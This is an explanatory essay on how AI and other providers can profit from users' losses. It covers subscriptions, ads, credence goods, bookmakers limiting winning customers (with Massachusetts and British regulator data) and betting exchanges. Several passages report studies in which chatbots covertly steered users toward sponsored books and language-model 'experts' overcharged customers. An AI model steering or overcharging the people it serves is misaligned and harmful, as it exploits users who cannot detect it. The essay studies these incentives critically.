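# What happens when an AI provider profits from its users' losses

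## How a provider can gain when its user loses

A person or company that advises or serves someone has a conflict of interest when it gains from advice or design that is worse for that person. A doctor who sells the drugs he prescribes has one, and so does a broker whose commission depends on which fund the client buys. Companies that offer AI products, such as chatbots, trading assistants or betting apps, can have one too. Whether the company does better when the user does well, does better when the user does badly, or does equally well either way depends on how the product makes money.

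The conflict is sharpest when the provider is the user's counterparty, the party on the other side of a bet or trade, who gains what the user loses. Extraction here means raising the provider's profit through an action that leaves the user worse off than an available alternative would. Someone who loses 20 dollars betting on a football match, but enjoys the match more because of the bet, has bought entertainment, so the bookmaker's gain is not extraction. Offering a bonus to a customer who is trying to stop betting probably is extraction.

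### Five ways to earn from a user

A bookmaker sets odds and takes the other side of its customers' bets, so it loses a dollar for every dollar they win. If a customer stakes 1,000 dollars a year and loses 5 percent of it, the bookmaker makes 50 dollars. If she learns to break even, it makes nothing, and if she wins 5 percent, it loses 50 dollars. This is why some bookmakers limit the bets of customers who win. Some brokers also take the other side of their clients' trades, and so profit when their clients lose.

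Other companies charge the same fee for each transaction, whoever gains from it. A broker who takes a dollar per trade earns 200 dollars on 200 trades whether the client ends the year up or down. A client who does well may even bring in more, since people with money left keep trading. The broker's and client's interests conflict over how often to trade. If the client would have done better with ten trades, honest advice would cost the broker 190 dollars in fees.

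When a provider's revenue grows with engagement (minutes, messages, return visits), it can profit from people who come back every day whether the product helps them or they regret using it. Companion apps, whose chatbots play a friend or partner, often earn money this way. They are counterparties to their users only in a loose sense, because one side of a bet wins what the other loses, while an hour of conversation can leave both the user and the company better off. Long use alone therefore doesn't prove harm. Showing that users lose requires other evidence, such as a comparison of people randomly assigned to different amounts of use.

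A provider can also earn money from third parties such as advertisers. Advertisers usually want sales, so the provider's profit rises when the user buys a sponsor's product, whether or not it suits the user. This creates a conflict only when another product would suit the user better. The provider then gains by steering, which means moving the user toward the option that earns the provider more.

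A subscription fee rewards a provider for benefiting its users only to the extent that they actually decide whether to renew, and a user who keeps paying after the service has stopped benefiting them can be very profitable. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) used payment-card records to study ten large American subscription services. Cancellations jumped in the months when subscribers received a replacement card, which usually forces a decision because the billing details have to be entered again. The paper estimated that inertia raised sellers' revenue by an average of 87 percent if the cause was inattention, compared with subscribers who paid full attention, and by 120 percent if the cause was the hassle of cancelling, compared with subscribers who faced none. If the cause was inattention, the increase ranged from 14 percent at one service to more than 200 percent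 at another. These estimates take the people who signed up as given, and they would be smaller if customers foresaw their own forgetfulness.

### The retention trade-off

A provider that takes too much from its users loses them, and this limits every payment structure above. Suppose an action earns the firm 10 dollars now and raises the chance that the user leaves by 5 percentage points. If the firm expects to earn another 100 dollars from that user, the expected cost is 5 dollars and the action pays. If it expects another 300 dollars, the expected cost is 15 and the action does not pay. The break-even point is 200. In general, the action pays when

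immediate gain > (rise in the probability of leaving) × (the user's remaining value to the firm).

Each term on the right can be too small to protect the user. Remaining value is low for a user who is about to run out of money or quit anyway, so the firm has little reason to hold back. It is negative when the firm is the counterparty to a skilled customer. At minus 300 dollars, the 5-point rise in the chance of leaving earns the firm another 15 dollars. And if the user never notices what happened, the chance of leaving barely changes, so almost any gain is enough to make the user's loss profitable for the firm.

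*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) formally models a company whose AI system answers questions and that chooses at each query whether to include an ad. An ad brings in money immediately, while an ad-free answer improves the user's experience, which makes the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. The company's best policy is to show an ad only when its revenue exceeds the long-run value of leaving it out. Stronger competition favors ad-free answers, because fewer users put up with ads and because loyalty is worth more when users can easily go elsewhere. In simulations with 500 users over 20 periods, showing ads constantly earned more early on but then lost users and subscriptions, and a later switch to ad-free answers did not make up the loss.

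That is encouraging, but the model assumes that exposure to ads drives people away, so it is less informative about influence that users do not recognise.

A provider and a user share some interests even when they disagree, and *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) examines how much cooperation this can support. In its model, a user reports data to an AI system whose owner prefers a somewhat different result from the one the user wants. Both know this, so the user slants the report and the system discounts it. When the result is a single number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand, the report can affect the outcome only if the two sides' preferred results are less than a quarter of the scale apart. Otherwise, the report gives the system no reliable information. When the result consists of several numbers and the spread of possibilities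 is symmetric, some useful communication is possible however large the gap, because the two sides can still inform each other about matters on which they agree. Loosely, a shopping assistant with a stake in which brand the user buys may still give reliable advice about size.

### When an incentive becomes extraction

A provider may have an incentive to take value from users but be unable to act on it. Acting on it is much easier when the provider can choose what users see and can tell them apart, when users cannot judge what they got, and when leaving is hard or competition is weak.

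An exchange that matches orders by a published rule has little discretion, while an assistant that picks a few products out of thousands and describes them in its own words has a lot. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested chatbots instructed to promote randomly chosen sponsored books. With these chatbots, 61.2 percent of participants picked a sponsored book, compared with 22.4 percent with a search page that ranked such books near the top. Most participants noticed no steering.

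*Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) gives an example that shows why it matters whether a provider can tell its users apart. A bank with no competitors charges one fee for keeping an account and another for each dollar of overdraft. Half its customers are naive, meaning they mistakenly overdraw by 2 dollars more than they expect to and get no benefit from it. The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic, not realism. If the bank cannot tell which customers are naive, its most profitable overdraft fee is 1 dollar per dollar overdrawn, and each naive customer loses 2 dollars to the mistake. If it can tell, it charges naive customers 2 dollars per dollar overdrawn, and each loses 4 dollars. Careful customers then pay no overdraft fee, but the bank takes the difference back through their account fee.

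If the heavy overdrafters had simply valued the convenience, the same knowledge would have led the bank to *cut* their overdraft fee and charge them more for the account. So it matters whether a company learns its customers' tastes or their mistakes. Heidhues and Kőszegi had only limited direct evidence that firms sort customers by naïveté, but argued from the incentives that firms likely do.

Buyers cannot judge the quality of some products even after buying them. Economists call these credence goods, a category that Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, use the car mechanic as their main example. The customer can see that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part. An expert can therefore do too little (undertreatment), do more than the problem requires (overtreatment), or do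 the cheap repair and bill for the expensive one (overcharging). They cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This is suggestive at best, because doctors may just be healthier.

Financial advice is similar. A client can see that a trade lost money but cannot easily tell whether the advice was bad or the trade was just unlucky.

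According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer, markets can keep such experts honest under fairly strict conditions. Customers must be alike, and getting the diagnosis from one expert and the repair from another must be costly. In addition, either the customer must be able to verify which treatment he received, or a liability rule must protect him from one that is too cheap to work. Experts then gain by committing to prices that remove the temptation to cheat. The requirement that customers be alike fits poorly with an assistant that adapts to each user.

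Replacing the human expert with an AI does not solve the problem either. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports simulations in which language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, played both experts and customers. Under a liability rule, the experts had to fix the customer's problem but could bill for any treatment they chose. They always overcharged unless instructed to dislike unequal outcomes. Instructing them to maximise both sides' total gains did not prevent overcharging, although it had led to the least fraud when customers could verify the treatment. Despite the overcharging, customers did better than if they had stayed away, and all of them kept coming.

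### Why competition may not remove the charge

Leaving is the user's last defence, but a more honest competitor may not exist. The economists Gabaix and Laibson explained why in their 2006 paper, *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*.

Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a hotel room that costs 100 dollars to provide. Guests do not think about parking, telephone calls and room service when they book, and end up spending 20 dollars on them. For simplicity, these extras cost the hotel nothing. Competition pushes the advertised price down to 80 dollars. Suppose a rival charges 100 dollars with all extras free and advertises the first hotel's extra charges. A guest who understands the advertisement can still book the 80-dollar room, bring his own phone and take a taxi. If that inconvenience is worth 10 dollars to him, the room costs him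 90 dollars in all, so he stays with the first hotel. The rival has paid to inform him and won no business, so it has no reason to advertise the charges. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

This result holds only if enough customers are naive. A hotel that hides its extras can charge 20 dollars for them but collects only from naive guests, while one that openly charges 10 dollars collects from everyone, because avoiding the charge would take 10 dollars' worth of inconvenience. Hiding the extras is therefore more profitable when more than half the guests are naive. If three-quarters are naive, the model's competitive room price is 85 dollars. Naive guests then pay 105 dollars in total, while careful guests pay 85 and bear 10 dollars' worth of inconvenience. The hotel earns no excess profit, and the amount naive guests overpay goes largely to the careful guests.

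The result is considerably weaker if customers learn. Suppose each guest faces the extras ten times. If naive guests pay eight times before catching on, the share of naive guests needed to sustain hidden charges in the model rises from 50 to 62.5 percent. If they catch on after paying twice, no share is large enough. Gabaix and Laibson expected particular hidden fees to fade for this reason, but they also expected new naive customers to arrive and firms to invent new fees.

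Heidhues and Kőszegi find something similar in their example of a bank. Competition lowers the account fee, which customers compare, but does not change the overdraft fee, because people do not shop around for something they do not expect to buy.

### What AI changes

None of this theory requires AI. The first thing AI adds is prediction about individuals. A bank can guess much better who will overdraw by mistake if it has detailed records of its customers' behaviour. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that uses AI to learn which products are "glossy", meaning they look better to a user than they are. If the false impression fades quickly, exploiting it earns little and the platform's knowledge helps users. If it lasts, the platform profits by offering glossy, low-quality products, and a larger catalogue makes this worse. A plain-language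 summary, *A model of behavioral manipulation*, leaves open whether several competing platforms would manipulate less than one. The model is theoretical and isn't tested on data, but like the hotel example, it suggests looking at how long users take to discover the mistake.

AI also makes persuasive conversation cheap. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who were paid 140 pounds an hour, in text conversations that asked for real donations to Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective. In a separate test on political opinions, the AI's advantage over coached champion debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, which suggests that the advantage comes from producing more information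 faster. How far these results apply to gambling or trading is an open question.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that the computing for one persuasive conversation costs about 5 cents. The total rises to 3.68 dollars with the advertising needed to get a stranger to talk to the chatbot. A company whose users open its app every day has already paid most of the cost of reaching them.

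The same abilities can work for the user. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car rental market much like the hotel example, with a daily rate below cost and two charges in the small print. Language models played the renters, their assistants and the sellers. Unassisted renters read the terms on 82.5 percent of days but cancelled a pre-ticked extra in time on only 36 percent of rentals. With an assistant that could cancel for them, the extra was cancelled in time on 97 percent. Assisted renters saved 13.7 dollars per rental day while sellers' policies stayed fixed and 8.7 dollars after sellers adapted, of which 3.7 dollars came from ending fewer days without a car. Renters without an assistant paid about the same as before, although the theory of hidden charges had predicted that they would pay more. Simulated renters read far more small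 print than real ones do, so the amounts should not be taken literally. None of the assistants had an owner who earned money from the extra, which may not be true of a commercial product.

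## Bookmakers that limit customers who win

A bookmaker makes money by offering odds slightly worse than fair. In a tennis match between two equally good players, fair odds would be 2.00, so a winning bet of 100 pounds would return 200 pounds, including the stake. The bookmaker instead offers 1.91 on each player, so the same bet returns 191 pounds. A customer who picks the winner half the time gets back 95.50 pounds on average for every 100 she stakes, a loss of 4.5 percent. To break even, she would have to be right 52.4 percent of the time (1 divided by 1.91).

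A customer who is right 55 percent of the time gets back an average of 105.05 pounds for every 100 bet. Over 1,000 bets of 100 pounds, the bookmaker makes 4,500 pounds from a customer who guesses and loses 5,050 to the skilled one.

Bookmakers deal with this by giving every account a stake factor, a multiplier that sets the customer's maximum bet relative to the default limit. If the default limit is 100 pounds, a stake factor of 10 percent holds the skilled customer to 10 pounds a bet, and his 1,000 bets then cost the firm 505 pounds instead of 5,050. If the default limit were 1,000 pounds, the same factor would still allow his usual bets and save the firm nothing. If he gets annoyed at the lower limit and leaves, the firm saves the other 505 pounds too. A stake factor can also raise the limit. At 200 percent, a customer who guesses and always bets the maximum is worth 9,000 pounds instead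 of 4,500.

### Why bookmakers take sides

A firm that fears skilled customers could try to avoid betting against anyone. In stock markets, firms called market makers continuously offer to buy and sell, and adjust their prices until buying and selling roughly balance. Bookmakers, however, announce a price and then barely change it. Levitt (2004), in *Why are gambling markets organised so differently from financial markets?*, asked how they can do this without losing money.

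He studied betting on the National Football League, the top league of American football. The usual bet is against a point spread, the number of points by which the favourite must win for a bet on it to pay. An earlier version of the paper, *How Do Markets Function?* (2002), reports that the spread changed only 1.4 times on average in the five days before a game, usually by half a point.

A bookmaker could survive by guessing in advance which spread will divide the money evenly. The losers then pay the winners, and the firm keeps its margin whatever the result. It could also survive by predicting games better than its customers do, losing on some games but earning its margin on average. A bookmaker that knows both the likely result and which team its customers like to back can earn more by deliberately setting the spread slightly wrong, against that team.

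Levitt's evidence came from a contest at an online bookmaker in the 2001–2002 season. The 285 entrants paid 250 dollars each and picked five games a week against the spread, which gave him about 20,000 picks. In almost half of the games, at least two-thirds of the picks fell on one side. Entrants preferred favourites, yet favourites beat the spread less than half the time. Levitt estimated that setting spreads to exploit this preference raised the bookmaker's gross profit margin by 20 to 30 percent, compared with setting them to draw equal money on both sides.

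His model shows where the extra profit comes from. Let p be the probability that the favourite beats the spread, f the share of the money bet on the favourite, and v the commission on losing bets, normally 10 percent. The bookmaker's expected profit per unit bet is

(2 + v)(f + p − 2pf) − 1.

If either p or f is one half, the profit is v/2, or 5 dollars per 100. If two-thirds of the money is on favourites and they beat the spread only 48 percent of the time, the profit rises to 6.40 dollars, 28 percent more. Someone who always backed the underdog would then win 52 percent of their bets, just short of the 52.4 percent needed to make money. Levitt found that real spreads were about as distorted as they could be without making that strategy profitable. More recent work by the economist Karl Whelan, listed in *Research on Economics of Sports Betting*, shows that the average bet loses more than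 the usual margin calculation suggests.

Levitt pointed out that people may enjoy backing favourites, in which case the worse price is part of what they pay for the fun, and not necessarily a mistake that bookmakers exploit. The contest was an imperfect stand-in for ordinary betting. Nobody won or lost money on individual picks, and 60 percent of the prize money went to the winner. Every pick also counted the same, so the data could not show whether a few people with large bankrolls were betting the other way.

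Levitt also found little evidence that anyone in the contest could reliably beat the bookmaker. But each entrant made at most 85 picks, so a few skilled entrants could easily have gone unnoticed. Someone skilled enough to be right 55 percent of the time would average about 47 correct picks out of 85, compared with 42 or 43 for someone tossing a coin, and luck typically moves the total by four or five.

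Levitt assumes that the bookmaker offers every customer the same terms. Under that assumption, skilled bettors limit how far the bookmaker can distort its prices, because they can profit by betting against a large enough distortion. A bookmaker that can limit those bettors to a few pounds per bet would lose less to them, so it can offer everyone else worse prices.

### How a bookmaker recognises a skilled customer

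Past profit is a poor guide to skill. At odds of 1.91, a customer who guesses has a 31 percent chance of being ahead after 100 bets, and a customer who is right 55 percent of the time has about a 31 percent chance of being behind. After 1,000 bets, 7 percent of the guessers are still ahead.

Bookmakers can learn faster from closing line value, which compares the odds a customer took with the final odds before the event. If a customer backs a player at 2.10 and the odds fall to 1.91 by the start of the match, she has beaten the closing line by about 10 percent. If both players are equally likely to win, her bet was worth 105 pounds for every 100 staked, whether or not her player wins. A customer who keeps beating the closing line probably knows something, or at least reacts faster than the bookmaker.

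### What Massachusetts found

The Massachusetts Gaming Commission began looking into limits in spring 2024. Its acting chairman, Jordan Maynard, accepted that bookmakers could block people who broke the rules but wondered whether they were also limiting customers who bet honestly (New England Public Media, 2024). He worried that these customers would turn to illegal bookmakers.

In December 2024 the Massachusetts Gaming Commission asked every licensed operator how many customers it had. For each customer with a stake factor above or below the default, it also asked for the stake factor, a closing line value report and whether the customer had a VIP host, an employee who looks after valued customers and offers them incentives. In June 2025 it asked for the same information on the same accounts. The operators took part voluntarily and on a promise of confidentiality, so the public has only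 a summary by Carrie Torrisi, head of the sports wagering division, in the Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025).

Customers who consistently beat the closing line were more likely to have lowered limits, and those who did not were more likely to have raised ones. Customers with raised limits were also far more likely to be VIPs, while very few limited customers were. The Commission had set out to learn whether operators tend to cut the limits of customers who show signs of winning and raise the limits of those who show signs of losing, and Torrisi concluded that they do.

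On average, operators had limited 0.64 percent of accounts. About 13 percent of the limited accounts could bet less than 1 percent of the default amount, and another 58 percent could bet between 1 and 24 percent of it. Only 18 percent could still bet half the default or more.

The second request showed that limits mostly did not follow performance. Over six months, most customers kept the same stake factor even if their closing line value had changed substantially. Six months is short, and a bookmaker might reasonably wait for more bets before changing a customer's limit. Still, a customer wrongly marked as skilled may stay limited for a long time.

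Torrisi's analysis shows the direction of the link between closing line value and stake factor, but the Commission published no figure for its strength, and Torrisi noted that other factors probably affect limits too. The 0.64 percent counts accounts rather than people, and one person may have limited accounts with several bookmakers. In April 2025 the Commission asked operators whether they use AI to set stake factors or choose VIPs, and again promised to keep their answers confidential.

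### What the British figures add

Britain's regulator, the Gambling Commission, collected figures for a much larger market. Its chief executive, Andrew Rhodes, reported in the blog post *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK* (23 July 2025) that some of the largest online bookmakers had 14,923,840 active accounts in 2024 and had restricted 643,779 of them, or 4.31 percent, for commercial reasons.

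Bookmakers most often restricted accounts by reducing the stake factor, which they did to 62 percent of restricted accounts, and some accounts faced more than one kind of restriction. Bookmakers closed 52 percent, often after first cutting their stakes. They set the stake factor to zero on 19 percent, which leaves an account open but unable to bet, and barred 6 percent from particular markets such as horse racing.

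| | Massachusetts, December 2024 | Britain, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with a reduced stake factor | 0.64% | 2.68% |
| Of these, held below 1% of the normal maximum | 12.7% | 22.4% |
| Of these, still allowed at least half the normal maximum | 17.7% | 13.5% |

The British rate is about four times as high, though the comparison is rough because the British figure covers only active accounts. In both places, bookmakers that cut a customer's stakes usually cut them drastically. According to Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures*, almost 60 percent of the British accounts with reduced stake factors could bet no more than a tenth of the normal maximum.

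Restrictions are far more common among readers of the same newspaper. *Betting account restrictions on the rise* reports that 31.9 percent of the almost 10,000 bettors in the newspaper's survey had faced restrictions on at least one account in the past year, up from 25.6 percent in 2023. People who read a racing newspaper and answer its survey probably bet more, and more seriously, than the average account holder, and they may have several accounts each. So both figures can be right, because many committed bettors can face restrictions even when few accounts overall are restricted.

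Rhodes also compared lifetime profits and found that 46.78 percent of restricted accounts were in profit, against 25.42 percent of all active accounts. If those percentages hold across the whole sample, bookmakers had restricted about 8 percent of the accounts in profit and 3 percent of those in loss. Accounts in profit were therefore about two and a half times as likely to be restricted as accounts in loss, but more than nine in ten of them faced no restrictions. Many of these unrestricted accounts probably belonged to people who had made a few lucky bets and were still good customers for the bookmaker.

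Just over half of the restricted accounts (51.29 percent) were in loss. This may be weaker evidence than it appears against the complaint that bookmakers simply throw out winners, because some of those customers may have been skilled but unlucky. A bookmaker that acts on closing line value can limit people before they have won anything. Other customers may have been losing at one bookmaker while winning at another, and some may have been ordinary losing customers whom the bookmaker misjudged. The British figures do not include closing line value, so we cannot tell from them how large each group was.

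### The bookmakers' case

Bookmakers reply that limits protect them from adverse selection, the risk that the people who accept a price know more than the firm that posted it. They offer odds on too many events to price each one carefully. If a price is wrong, informed customers will take it and everyone else will leave it alone. Cory Fox of FanDuel, one of the largest American bookmakers, told the Massachusetts commissioners that limits help the company "avoid unsustainable losses", according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette. He mentioned customers who exploit pricing errors and those who bet on a game while watching it from the stands. Operators also told the Commission that they limit people for their betting patterns, not their results.

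In the Massachusetts data, customers who beat the closing line are the ones who cost bookmakers money, and bookmakers do limit them more. But beating the closing line is a betting pattern that matters because it predicts who will win, so the distinction between patterns and results is weaker than it sounds. Adverse selection also doesn't explain why bookmakers raise limits for customers who fail to beat the line, since a firm that only wanted to protect itself could leave those limits at the default.

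Arbitrage is a more specific complaint. Suppose one bookmaker offers 2.10 on one tennis player and a competitor offers 2.05 on the other. Someone who splits 100 pounds between them in the right proportion gets back about 103.70 pounds whoever wins. This requires speed but no knowledge of tennis, and on average the money comes from whichever bookmaker has mispriced the match. Arbitrage also fits the British figures fairly well, because the bettor loses one of the two bets every time and can easily be behind at a particular firm.

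Bonus abuse needs no skill either. A free 50-pound bet on an even match at odds of 1.91 is worth 22.75 pounds on average if the bookmaker keeps the stake. A customer who collects such offers and never bets otherwise only costs the bookmaker money. It is unclear how often bookmakers limit customers for this, because neither regulator published figures on bonuses.

Another defence is that limits affect few people. BetMGM said it had limits on about 1 percent of its Massachusetts accounts, and FanDuel said that only 0.043 percent of bets were at the maximum allowed. InGame, a gambling news site, commented that the FanDuel figure is not very informative. Most people bet small amounts and never come near a maximum, so the number would be low even if FanDuel limited every skilled customer. The 0.64 percent figure is similarly uninformative, because if only 1 percent of customers could beat the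 odds in the long run, limiting 0.64 percent of accounts might be enough to stop most of them.

For ordinary customers, the most important defence of limits is that they keep odds good. InGame reported that Dustin Gouker, a consultant to the Massachusetts commission, told the commission in September 2025 that operators would probably offer fewer markets, worse odds and fewer promotions without limits.

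The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose people who are right 55 percent of the time stake 10 pounds of every 100 bet. To keep an overall margin of 4.5 percent, the bookmaker would have to cut its odds from 1.91 to 1.89, and customers who guess would lose about 5.4 percent of their stakes instead of 4.5. If skilled customers staked 30 pounds of every 100, the odds would fall to 1.85 and customers who guess would lose 7.3 percent. Skilled customers' share would probably grow if limits disappeared, since someone with a 5 percent advantage wants to bet as much as possible.

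Levitt's results suggest an effect in the opposite direction, because skilled bettors restrain a bookmaker that distorts its prices to exploit everyone else. Which effect is larger depends on how much skilled money there is and how biased the other customers are, and neither regulator measured these. Comparing British odds with odds in countries that have different rules would test the claim better than any of the figures on restricted accounts. France and Spain do not let bookmakers restrict the stakes of individual customers, according to SBC News' *UKGC seeks fair spotlight on commercial restrictions*, and an Australian rule guarantees customers a bet large enough to win a set amount.

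Rhodes also stressed that British bookmakers may legally choose whom to serve for commercial reasons, so long as they do not discriminate on grounds such as race or sex, and being good at betting is not a protected ground. The law firm Wiggin argues in *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed* that a bookmaker that has warned customers about possible restrictions can fairly impose them without giving reasons. But a board member of the campaign group American Bettors' Voice, who goes by the name Sigma Squirrel, compares a bookmaker to a shop that sets the price of its goods and then refuses to deal with the person who buys them, according to Blockport's *Massachusetts requires sportsbooks to disclose betting limits*.

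Limiting a winner mostly stops the bookmaker from losing money, and the customer can bet elsewhere if anyone will accept the bets. The Massachusetts findings about losing customers are more worrying, because the customers who get higher limits and personal hosts are disproportionately those whose bets show no sign of skill. Some of them surely enjoy larger bets and can afford them. Stake factors alone cannot show whether others lose more than they would have chosen to.

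### The Massachusetts notice rule

Torrisi's memo listed several options for the Commission. The Commission could require operators to review every limited customer by hand every six months, or study a cap on the share of customers an operator may limit. It could also study whether to tie raised limits to lowered ones, so that an operator that held one customer to 1 percent of the default limit could let no customer bet more than 199 percent of it.

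In February 2026 the Commission unanimously approved a disclosure rule, which took effect on 1 June and makes Massachusetts the first American state to regulate limits. Operators may still limit any customer, but they must tell the customer within 48 hours, give a specific reason and say which markets the limit covers. One operator had suggested telling customers that the limit was "due to a business decision", which a commissioner called "kind of offensive". Edelstein (2026) reported in *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You'll Now Know Why* that each further cut requires a new notice, and that customers limited before the rule must get one too. Operators must keep the notices so that the Commission can audit them.

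The first notices were slightly more specific. DraftKings told one customer that it had seen activity "indicative of targeting perceived market inefficiency", according to Legal Sports Report's *MA Sports Betting Apps Notify Limited Bettors But Questions Remain*. Most of the Fanatics notices the site saw mentioned "a network of restricted users" and possible arbitrage. Customers learned roughly what kind of behaviour the bookmaker objected to, but not which of their bets had prompted the limit. Card Player (2026) quoted a customer who thought his Fanatics notice was a strange way of saying that he had been profitable.

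Commission staff allege in a memo that Fanatics failed to notify 132 customers whom it limited between 29 July and 7 September 2026 (Mullan, 2026, *Massachusetts Reviews Fanatics, BetMGM Compliance Lapses*). The Commission discussed the case in November and had not announced a penalty by then.

Soon after the rule took effect, several bettors reported that bookmakers had closed their accounts instead of sending a notice. Blockport, which relayed these reports, gave no numbers and named no companies, so the reports are weak evidence of a general practice. A Commission spokesperson said that the rule dealt with limits and was written without closures in mind, and the Commission promised to follow up if closing accounts instead of sending notices became widespread. Bookmakers would have a reason to do this, since closing a skilled customer's account loses them no future profit. In Britain, where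 no such rule applies, they had already closed about half of the accounts they restricted.

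## Betting exchanges and prediction markets

Customers of a betting exchange bet against each other, and the exchange charges a commission, usually on winnings. It doesn't set odds or take bets itself, so a skilled customer takes money from other customers, not the exchange.

Suppose the two tennis bettors from the bookmaker example move to an exchange, where they each place 1,000 bets of 100 pounds at the fair odds of 2.00 and pay 2 percent commission on winning bets. The one who is right 55 percent of the time wins 55,000 pounds on 550 bets and pays 1,100 pounds in commission. He finishes 8,900 pounds ahead, compared with 5,050 pounds at the bookmaker. The one who guesses wins 500 bets and pays 1,000 pounds in commission. She finishes 1,000 pounds behind, compared with 4,500 pounds at the bookmaker.

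The exchange also collects commission from both customers' opponents. The skilled bettor's opponents win 450 bets and pay 900 pounds, and the guesser's opponents win 500 and pay 1,000. Each set of bets brings in 2,000 pounds in total, so on this arithmetic the exchange has no reason to expel either customer.

### How an exchange matches bets

Betfair handles about 90 percent of the money bet on betting exchanges. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Whelan (2026) uses a football match between Germany and Italy in March 2025 to explain how it works. Customers could back Italy (bet that it would win) at odds of 4.3, or lay Italy (bet that it would not) at 4.4. Someone who lays a team acts as the bookmaker for that bet.

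The price of 4.3 came from another customer, Alice, who had offered to take bets on Italy at those odds. If Jim accepts her offer for 1 pound, Betfair collects 1 pound from him and 3.30 from her, and holds the 4.30 until the match ends. Jim gets it if Italy wins, and Alice gets it otherwise. Betfair then takes its commission out of the winner's profit. The gap between 4.3 and 4.4 goes to the customers who post offers, not to Betfair.

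Economists call Alice a maker and Jim a taker. Jim could have been a maker too, by asking for 4.4 and waiting for someone to accept. His odds would have been better, but perhaps no one would have accepted the bet.

Betfair also shows how much money is available at each price. In this match, a bet of 135 pounds on Italy would have used up the offers at 4.3, and the next customer would have got 4.2. Demand for one side moves the odds, so nobody at Betfair has to decide who is likely to win. Automated programs do much of the trading.

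### Who posts, who accepts and what they lose

In Whelan's model of an exchange, people disagree about a team's chances but are right on average. Someone who thinks the team will win with probability p should accept the odds on the screen, instead of asking for better ones, if

p(A − 1)(1 − c) − (1 − p) > m × [p(B − 1)(1 − c) − (1 − p)].

Here A is the odds on the screen, B the better odds he could ask for, c the commission rate and m the chance that someone accepts his offer. The left side is his expected profit per pound if he takes the odds on the screen. The right side is his expected profit at the better odds, reduced to account for the chance that no one accepts his offer.

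Whelan infers from the gaps between Betfair's back and lay odds that about three in four of the best offers find a taker. With that rate and a commission of 2 percent, the model gives these choices for the Italy match:

| The bettor's estimate of Italy's chance | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Above 25.4% | Back Italy now at 4.3 |
| 23.1% to 25.4% | Ask to back Italy at 4.4 and wait |
| 22.9% to 23.1% | Don't bet |
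| 20.9% to 22.9% | Offer to lay Italy at 4.3 and wait |
| Below 20.9% | Lay Italy now at 4.4 |

The takers have the most extreme opinions. If the crowd is right on average, the takers are also the most mistaken, and they accept worse odds. They should therefore lose more than makers, and lose most on longshots. Suppose a team has a 10 percent chance of winning, but at the odds offered a taker who backs it needs it to win 11 percent of the time to break even. The taker then loses about 9 percent of his stake on average, before commission. The maker on the other side gains only about 1 percent of hers, because she has far more money at risk.

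Whelan tested this on Betfair's second-by-second records of more than 200,000 football matches from 2022 to 2024, which usually show who posted an offer (the maker) and who accepted it (the taker). The main sample was 902,568 bets on match results, placed just before kick-off. After commission, takers lost 2.5 percent of the money they risked and makers gained 0.6 percent. Takers' losses grew as their chances of winning fell, much as the model predicts. In a second sample of about 2.1 million bets on the number of goals, takers lost 2.2 percent.

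The model does much worse late in matches. At around the 87th minute, takers who bet on the least likely outcomes lost about 70 percent of their money, and makers who bet on longshots did almost as badly. Whelan suggests that people watching a match live make hasty judgements, perhaps because they are excited. Betfair didn't set the odds on these bets, and its customers on the other side made the profit.

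The 0.6 percent figure covers only offers that someone accepted, so it doesn't mean that anyone can make that much by posting offers. People may quickly accept the offers a maker misprices while her better ones wait in the queue.

### When a bookmaker has better odds

An exchange has a price only if a customer offers one. *The Liquidity Advantage of the Quote-Driven Market* (Flepp, Nüesch and Franck, 2017) compared 1.8 million bookmaker and exchange odds on the same 17,410 football matches. The bookmaker offered better odds when liquidity on the exchange was low, meaning little money was available to bet against.

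This fits Whelan's model, in which makers who expect few takers demand a wider gap between back and lay odds. Oxera's *Economics of betting* (2018) makes the similar point that although exchanges have lower costs than bookmakers with shops, someone who wants to bet a lot on an unpopular event may not find enough money on the other side.

A provider that profits from its customers' losses can still be the cheaper choice for some of them. A casual bettor on a minor match may get better odds from a bookmaker than on an exchange. A skilled bettor benefits less, since the bookmaker may let him stake only a few pounds at those odds.

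### Why exchanges still care who wins

An exchange has no stake in who wins a given bet, but it profits when people bet more. If the guesser places 2,000 bets instead of 1,000, she loses another 1,000 pounds on average, and the exchange gains all of it. A broker who charges for every trade has the same conflict with customers. Competition limits what an exchange can charge per bet, but the exchange still wants more bets. Betfair cut its basic commission from 5 percent to 2 percent, the rate its rivals Betdaq and Matchbook charged.

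Winners can also cost an exchange money over time. Suppose the guesser deposits 1,000 pounds, bets 100 pounds at a time until she runs out, and never deposits again. Against people who are no better than she is, she loses about 1 pound per bet, so her money lasts about 1,000 bets and the exchange ends up with all of it. Against the skilled bettor, she loses 10.90 pounds per bet and runs out after about 92 bets. The exchange collects about 183 pounds in commission, and the skilled bettor gets the other 817.

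Betfair has charged its most successful customers extra since September 2008, when it introduced the Premium Charge. Cobb (2008) reported in *Betfair faces criticism for massive rise in charges* that the change raised these customers' rate from around 5 percent to 20 percent. Betfair said the charge would affect fewer than 0.5 percent of customers, and that over 98 percent of winning customers would not have paid it in the previous year.

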